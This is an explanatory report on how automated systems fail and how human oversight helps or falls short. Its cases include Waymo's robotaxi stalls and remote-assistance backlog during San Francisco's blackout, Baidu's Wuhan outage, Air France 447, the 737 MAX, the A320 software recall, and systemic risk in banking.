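In early January a Waymo representative declined to tell the commission how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the number three weeks later, and the March hearing relied on that disclosure. Some accounts of the hearing mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both refer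 to more than 1,500 robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

The total is also a rough measure of harm. It overstates the problem by including cars that were stuck behind other traffic or waiting at a crowded merge, but it counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo's crews, tow trucks or first responders had to move the remaining cars manually. SFCTA reports at least 63 removals, while a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks moved 62 cars and first responders moved two. These totals are close, though they include some cars that had already parked out of the way. The sources differ more on who moved the cars. City records show first responders moving a car in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew about.

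### How a small team falls behind

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

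An example shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. The number of agents, 70, is real, and Cyprus Mail put the fleet at over 2,500 cars in December, but the request rates are invented. If each request takes one minute, the agents can answer 70 a minute. If each of 2,500 cars sends one request an hour, the agents receive about 42 a minute and are busy 60% of the time.

Suppose a blackout causes 800 of the cars to each send a request every five minutes. Those cars send 160 requests a minute and the other 1,700 still send 28, for a total of about 188. The backlog grows by 118 a minute. After ten minutes, nearly 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 17 minutes.

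At these rates, the agents would have no spare capacity left once about 155 cars, or 6% of the fleet, were affected, far fewer than 800. If the lights came back on after ten minutes and requests returned to normal, the agents would need more than 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

This version assumes that a car keeps sending requests while its earlier ones are unanswered. If each car instead sends one request and waits for an answer, the backlog can't grow forever, because waiting cars send no new requests. With the same numbers, the delay would level off at about 12 minutes. Even then, an affected car would stand still for 12 minutes for every five it drove, and around 570 of the 800 cars would be standing at any moment.

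Computer networks have the same problem. Educated Guesswork's *Self-Driving Vehicles, Monoculture, and You* describes how a busy server that restarts can go down again because every machine tries to reconnect at once. The standard remedy is for each machine to wait a random time before trying, and to double the wait after each failure. This works less well for a car at a junction, because it blocks the road while it waits.

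### Backlog or lost signal

Sources disagree about whether the backlog was the main cause. Waymo says it was. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the 5G mobile network failed along with the power, so the cars lost contact with their base. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered both possibilities soon after the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He also suggested that the software might have rejected the helpers' recommendations, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive won't clear that kind of jam if the car at the front asked last.

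The backlog is the better supported explanation. Waymo described it in a formal filing to its regulator, and the trouble started hours after the first lights went dark, which fits an overload that built up slowly. But the published numbers don't fully explain how the backlog formed. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, requests would have averaged only about 11 a minute over the eleven hours. For 70 agents to fall behind, the requests must have been heavily bunched, taken much longer than a minute each, or gone to only some of the agents. Patchy mobile coverage could also have slowed the answers.

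Waymo could settle this by publishing the number of requests and how long each one waited, but there is little sign that it will. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an inquiry in early 2026 in which all seven American companies questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles.

### The burden on dispatchers and firefighters

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the fire, police and emergency departments, gives the city's account. The table below combines the filing's times with Waymo's timeline and the mayor's text messages quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

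| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote helpers surge |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue |
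| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire truck |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and staff call again to ask when a crew will reach the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |
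| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At Grant Avenue, the first fire crew got through in four minutes, but the Waymo delayed a second crew. The car at the substation was in the way long before the requests surged, so the backlog of requests can't explain every obstruction.

The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 instead of its usual 507. Most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with robotaxis, and dispatchers waiting for Waymo were not available to answer them.

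We can't say exactly how much of the disruption Waymo caused. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. But the power cut would have jammed the streets anyway, and the agency says the two effects are hard to separate. It also says its staff were too busy to record everything, so 42 is probably an undercount.

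Still, this is good evidence of a loss of societal safety. Public emergency workers did a private company's roadside work when the city could least spare them. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, said they had become "a default roadside assistance", and at the hearing Waymo agreed that this was wrong. Smith goes further, saying first responders are effectively subsidising the industry. San Francisco has little power to change this, since state agencies regulate the cars and keep much of the data on where and how long they stop confidential.

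Dispatchers had trouble with the same hotline before the blackout. On 8 June 2025 they made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in total, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted its chief executive. California had already passed a law, AB 1777, that from July 2026 requires operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

### Wuhan: losing the link altogether

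On the evening of 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began reporting that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped in the middle of the road. According to The Standard, police said that a "system failure" had stopped the cars, that passengers had got out safely with no injuries, and that the investigation was continuing. A traffic officer said in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet that at least 100 cars had stopped. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000, so roughly a tenth of it stopped.

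Press accounts are more specific about the cause. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It described 80 to 100 cars standing on main roads and several rear-end collisions, and said traffic police had to rescue a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another passenger, whose screen showed that help would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and customer service blamed a network fault.

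A lost connection fits these details but does not by itself explain why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped. The other cars may have been parked or used a different server. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by September.

More helpers could have shortened the queue of requests in San Francisco but, if the press accounts are right, would not have helped in Wuhan, because no helper could contact the cars there.

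In both cities the cars' fallback was to stop, which companies tend to treat as the safe choice. Engineers call a safe fallback state a "minimal risk condition", but stopping in a traffic lane on a ring road is only minimal risk if everyone behind is paying attention. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He thinks that if a system pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably shouldn't qualify as level 4, the industry's term for a car that needs no human to take over.

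Recovery was slow. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites unnamed people who said regulators had also stopped issuing new licences nationwide, so companies couldn't add cars or enter new cities. Rival services kept running. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that authorisations were in force again.

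On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could order Baidu's robotaxis again in three districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on quieter suburban roads, with some customers unable to get a car. Wuhan could presumably manage four months without the service because it still had taxis with drivers. The same suspension would be much harder for a city that had lost them.

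China responded with a draft mandatory national standard that would make the cars less dependent on people. The draft, completed on 16 June, would require the driving system to handle the situation itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. According to 凤凰网, the system would not be allowed to pass the problem to remote helpers. Baidu also changed its terms. Its August risk notice lists network faults, power failures and hacking among the known risks, and treats anyone who orders a ride as having accepted them.

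### Crowds and construction zones

San Francisco had another jam on 4 July 2026, this time without a power cut, when more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes and some ran out of battery, even though the city had planned ahead and used a geofence, a virtual boundary meant to manage the traffic. Tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion, and some removals took three to four hours.

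A crowd that size would have caused jams with human drivers too, but in this case the stalled cars were blocking roads that the repair crews depended on. Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data with cities and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

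In November, the problem was that Waymos failed to stop when they should have. On 5 November, three drove into a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how another tried the next day to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Several officers had to block it with their patrol cars.

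California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November with an order barring Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the agency as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions, but also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the cars still run on surface streets.

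The order has no end date. The DMV will lift it when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It was still in force around 20 November, when Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported on it.

The agency could act this narrowly because rules it adopted in April let it restrict part of a fleet's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). It didn't have to wait for an injury or show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers on average. This seems right for a fault that every car may share. The danger also falls mainly on road workers, who are too few to affect an average much.

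### More helpers or fewer

Two experts drew opposite lessons from the blackout. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the federal road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the whole point of remote operations is to have people there when the system doesn't respond as it should. She wants federal rules that guarantee backup staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. He thinks less human interference would have been safer.

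Riggs has the stronger argument on dark traffic lights. In the illustrative example, the company would need at least 188 agents to keep up with 800 affected cars. If all 2,500 cars requested help every five minutes, it would need 500 agents and would pay most of them to wait for a disaster. That would be expensive but not absurd, since cities pay firefighters on roughly the same basis. With 800 cars affected, removing three-quarters of the blackout requests would bring demand just below what 70 agents can handle.

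Waymo responded mostly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It told the commission that a sudden surge in requests now triggers an internal alert, and that it can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes product director Chinmay Jain as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

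The freeway incidents fit poorly with Riggs's broader view. The cars drove into closed lanes, and in the other case people in patrol cars had to stop them. Nobody has suggested that the cars were waiting for a human answer. A company that removes confirmation requests because they are usually unnecessary also removes some chances to catch this kind of mistake.

Remote helpers also make mistakes. According to a federal investigation cited in the Markey report, a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

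The two lessons conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. A car should be able to get out of the way without anyone's approval, since the approver may be busy or the network may be down. Firefighters still need a person to answer the phone, and a stranded car needs someone to fetch it. Waymo's mistake was to let one overload slow both kinds of help. SFCTA reports that the company blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to its cars.

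American rules barely address any of this. The Markey report found no federal standards for remote assistance, and much of it covers where the helpers are based, which driving licences they hold and how fast their connections are. Those details may matter on an ordinary day, but in the blackout the extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines was trivial next to a wait of several minutes. Cummings and Koopman would make permits stricter as fleets grow, and SFMTA asked for emergency plans that also scale with fleet size. Tying requirements to fleet size is a better approach, because a team that copes with 100 cars that need help at once can fail completely with 800.

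One large advantage of shared software is that a single correction can reach every car. After the blackout, Waymo rolled out fleet-wide updates on how to behave at dark signals, while nobody could retrain every human driver in a city that way. But the correction has to work. In May, after seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes, Waymo paused freeway trips, then recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software fix. The cars began returning to freeways in July and were driving into construction zones again by November. Waymo is now testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

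## Pilots and automation in airliners

An airliner in flight can't stop when something goes wrong, as a robotaxi can, so a pilot or a computer has to keep flying it through any failure. Airlines use a hybrid system, in which an autopilot flies most of the trip while two pilots monitor it and take over when it reaches its limits. The system is very safe. By Boeing's count, jets worldwide had 388 accidents in about 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016, or one in roughly 630,000 flights. But this rate doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the pilots.

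### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer couldn't automate. These tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the operator must also watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

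Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator changes a setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but a rusty one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately has no such preparation and may not have been paying much attention. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

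So automation leaves the operator with less practice than usual at a moment when they need more skill. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators see so few failures. She also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have.

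Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depended on how fast the system fails, and she did not conclude that designers should remove people. If a system can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it. If there are several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. For failures between these speeds, people can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly in a simulator. This is a more precise version of the view that people help when failures are slow, and she published it long before the accidents below, so it was not made to fit them.

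### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from recorders raised from the seabed almost two years later.

An A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow, so that it can tolerate the loss of one. That night ice crystals probably blocked more than one at about the same time, so the redundancy failed. When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

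The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were in charge.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the flying pilot adds thrust and raises the nose again |
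| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost at once |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault made the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds, and the aircraft would have flown on safely if the pilots had kept its pitch and thrust roughly as they were. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, which worked for a while. But neither pilot started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the crew never recognised the stall.

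The warning system made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the speed measurements had become invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, making the action seem wrong.

Most of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The copilots had to take over within seconds, at night and in turbulence, after hours of watching the autopilot. The one at the controls had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings, and most hours on long flights are spent in automated cruise. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot had training in hand-flying at high altitude. It also says that neither had training in flying with doubtful airspeeds, but BEA lists a simulator exercise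 on this for both of them in the 2008–09 training season. They lacked practice at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently.

The accident less clearly supports full automation. The autopilot stopped working as soon as its inputs disagreed, leaving the pilots as the only fallback. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control. But holding pitch and thrust steady for half a minute is a simple rule that a computer could follow at least as well as a startled person. The accident is better evidence against the way the autopilot handed control to the pilots than against having pilots.

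Other research suggests that Bainbridge was more right about thinking than about hand-flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. The study was small, but its results match the A330 crew's biggest problem, which was failing to understand what was happening.

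In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, much as Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. If Casner's results hold more widely, pilots also need practice diagnosing faults, and a routine manual landing in good weather gives them little of that. Similar concerns have since arisen about doctors who use diagnostic software.

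### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the A330's automation, which disengaged when its data went bad, the Boeing 737 MAX's software kept acting on bad data, and the pilots had to counteract it. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

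In both accidents, the sensor feeding MCAS gave a false high reading soon after take-off. The Lion Air captain countered the software more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who countered it less effectively. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. According to flight data, they switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

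In its safety case, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they had trained for, and respond correctly within about four seconds. This assumption let Boeing rate an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

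The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, explained in a 2019 safety recommendation why four seconds was unrealistic. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement alone. A faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude alerts, and Boeing hadn't tested that combination. Pilots also had little chance of identifying MCAS as the cause, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

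Boeing had assumed that the crew would react within a fixed time. In the formula for two checkers, this amounts to assuming that the pilots' errors were independent of the machine's. But the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also confused the pilots, so both safeguards were likely to fail together.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. So people can sometimes recover from this failure. But the crew's success hid the danger from others. Indonesia's investigators found that their written report omitted the shaking control column and the use of the cutoff switches, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

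Every MAX had the flaw because they all ran the same software. Since sensors break independently, the crashes came more than four months apart rather than all at once, which left time to act after the first. The FAA responded to the Lion Air crash by ordering airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. In an analysis at the time, which the House committee later made public, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. After the second crash, regulators grounded all 387 aircraft in service, for 20 months in the United States.

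Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes make the aircraft safer mostly by reducing what pilots have to do.

Handovers remain a concern on the MAX. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports a different fault that could disengage an automated flight guidance system during an aborted landing, when the crew is already busy.

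### Faults that never become accidents

Accident investigations, like the crash survey behind the 94% figure, leave out the times when people prevented an accident. A working group on flight-deck automation, made up of American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers, tried to correct this in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). The group reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, and used data from more than 9,000 ordinary flights with a trained observer in the cockpit.

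The group's first finding was that pilots often reduce risks on ordinary flights and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. They deal with equipment faults, changed clearances from air traffic control and weather that differs from the forecast. The group also found weaknesses in manual flying, especially just after the automation hands over control. Some pilots relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene. The report therefore supports both the case for pilots and Bainbridge's worries about them.

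*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, 2019) estimates from observers' data that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. That is nearly 49 million of the 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016. If human error contributed to 80% of the 388 accidents in that period, a commonly cited share, it played a part in about 310. Pilots would then have managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

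The team also interviewed pilots and air traffic controllers about how they handle routine difficulties, searched incident reports for examples, and looked for signs of it in recorded flight data. Pilots described habits that no accident database records, such as planning for a runway change before anyone announces it.

The ratio of 157,000 to one counts malfunctions rather than prevented accidents, and many malfunctions are trivial. A broken sensor with two working backups may only need a note for the mechanics. Nobody knows how many of the 49 million flights would have crashed without a crew. But if more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would otherwise have ended in an accident, pilots prevented more accidents than human error contributed to. A lower share would be surprising in today's aircraft.

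But today's aircraft are the wrong comparison for full automation. Engineers leave many faults for the crew to handle because there is a crew, and they would design an aircraft without pilots to handle more of them itself. That aircraft would also fail in new ways. Holbrook's estimate is therefore a good reason to keep pilots in existing cockpits, but it is much weaker evidence about an aircraft designed to fly without them.

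### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this "extended minimum-crew operations", and it would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. European rules already allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up. The proposal would leave one pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

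EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of whether having one pilot on duty could be as safe as having two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is. The evidence came from literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two flight simulator experiments.

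Pilots flying alone got tired and bored. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In the other, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose an unsuitable airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned to the cockpit.

The second pilot is also the best available means of detecting a colleague's illness. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a person across the full range of symptoms. If the other pilot is asleep, waking them doesn't solve the problem immediately, because grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes. Pilots also leave the cockpit to use the toilet about every two hours on average.

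A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would leave both pilots with about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period in which one pilot flew alone while the other rested. But few pilots took part, and the test was not a hard one, since the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

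The study does not prove that reduced crews would be less safe. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to add, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those would make up for the missing pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues in a paper for the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot compensate for having only one pilot in the cockpit. The pilots it represents have jobs at stake, and the companies on the other side have a financial interest too.

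EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits on normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. This order seems right because the machine does the monitoring, as in automatic emergency braking, and a second pilot is still there when it makes a mistake.

Replacing the second pilot would also change how failures are distributed. Two pilots can share a blind spot, especially if they had the same training, but each crew is different. A monitoring program that can't recognise a certain kind of stroke would miss it in every aircraft that uses the program.

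### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's records.

The automation both caused the dive and ended it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says that the autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. The pilots could hardly have diagnosed the fault in that time. Their contribution was to divert to Tampa, where the aircraft landed safely.

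Airbus traced the likely cause to a new software version, L104, in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus (2025) said intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single energetic particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Engineers have long known about such bit flips. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that the main defence is redundancy. In one common arrangement, three channels do the same calculation and vote on the answer, so if a particle upsets one channel, the other two outvote it. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, but he calls this a guess, and the NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

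AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that Airbus developed L104 to improve safety by reducing the risk of losing control in flight. A routine update introduced the same weakness into about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service.

On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus and the regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before each aircraft's next passenger flight. Regulators feared that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Most airlines only had to reload the previous software version, which Airbus estimated would take about three hours per aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix (Airbus, 2025).

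The recall disrupted airlines, though far less than many had feared when the order came out. ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reports that the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates until 8 December and that JetBlue was still cancelling flights.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July. It continues to ban L104 from the affected aircraft but lets airlines install other approved versions as well as the old one. It still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor", so the exact cause remained unsettled more than eight months after the incident.

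Regulators handled the A320 flaw in 2025 much better than they handled the 737 MAX flaw after the first crash in 2018. They left the MAX's software in place and relied on pilots to counteract it, but they removed the A320's flaw after an incident in which nobody had died. The A320 problem may also have been more urgent. Particles usually strike one aircraft at a time, but if solar radiation was the trigger, a large solar storm could have affected many aircraft on the same day. Pilots would have been a poor defence because the worst case was structural damage within seconds.

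People did the repair instead, in thousands of hangars over a weekend. They could work that quickly because an aircraft on the ground is safe and because a trusted older version of the software existed. Without that version, airlines might have had to wait for engineers to write and certify a replacement. The MAX grounding lasted 20 months and involved 387 aircraft. A similar delay involving 6,000 aircraft would have severely disrupted air travel in much of the world.

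## Automated trading and market crashes

A trading program can place thousands of orders before anyone has read the first alert, whereas airlines had a weekend to fix the A320. Markets are also where economists have explained most clearly how making each part of a system safer can make the whole system less safe.

### The regulator's dilemma

*Individual Versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues, 2011) presents a model of bank failures. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail than one that bets on a single asset. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all fail in the same bad year. Massari (2011), in *A plan for better banking*, quotes Rand's summary: "When many banks do the same thing, simultaneous bank failures become very likely."

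The smallest version has two banks and two assets. Suppose the assets' yearly gains and losses are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Each bank fails if it loses more than its capital of 1.645σ, so a bank that holds only one asset fails in 5% of years.

If a bank puts a share w of its money in one asset and the rest in the other, the standard deviation of its result falls to σ·√(w² + (1−w)²). With an even split, that is 0.71σ. The same capital covers a loss of 2.33 standard deviations, so the bank fails in only 1% of years.

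| What the banks hold | One bank's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| A different single asset each | 5% | 0.25% |
| 70% in one asset and 30% in the other, with the two banks' main assets different | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Half in each asset, both banks alike | 1% | 1% |

From the first row to the last, each bank becomes five times safer, but a double failure becomes four times as likely. One disastrous asset can ruin both banks if they hold the same mix, whereas banks that hold different assets are both ruined only if both assets do very badly in the same year.

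The best row depends on how much worse it is to lose both banks than one. If losing both is less than about four times as harmful as losing one, the even split has the lowest expected harm. Between about four and 31 times, the 70/30 split has the lowest. Above that, it is best for each bank to hold a different asset. The harm probably grows faster than the number of failures, because surviving banks can take over a failed bank's customers, but no bank is left to do so if they all fail.

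Beale and colleagues call the middle row "diverse diversification". A bank acting in its own interest won't choose it, because it would raise its own risk by half to protect a system that includes its competitors. Beale proposed requiring a bank to hold more capital the more its strategy adds to systemic risk, without telling banks what to buy. He also warned that more uniform regulation around the world could make the next crash much worse.

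These numbers are illustrative. In a real crisis, assets that were independent for years tend to fall together, so holding different assets protects banks less than the table suggests. But other models give similar results. *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails* (Zhou, 2010) finds that a capital requirement makes each institution take less risk while strengthening the links between them.

The argument applies to other firms as well as banks. If every firm buys the trading program with the best record, each makes a sensible choice, but they all share that program's faults.

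### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, and the CFTC, its counterpart for futures, wrote the standard account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

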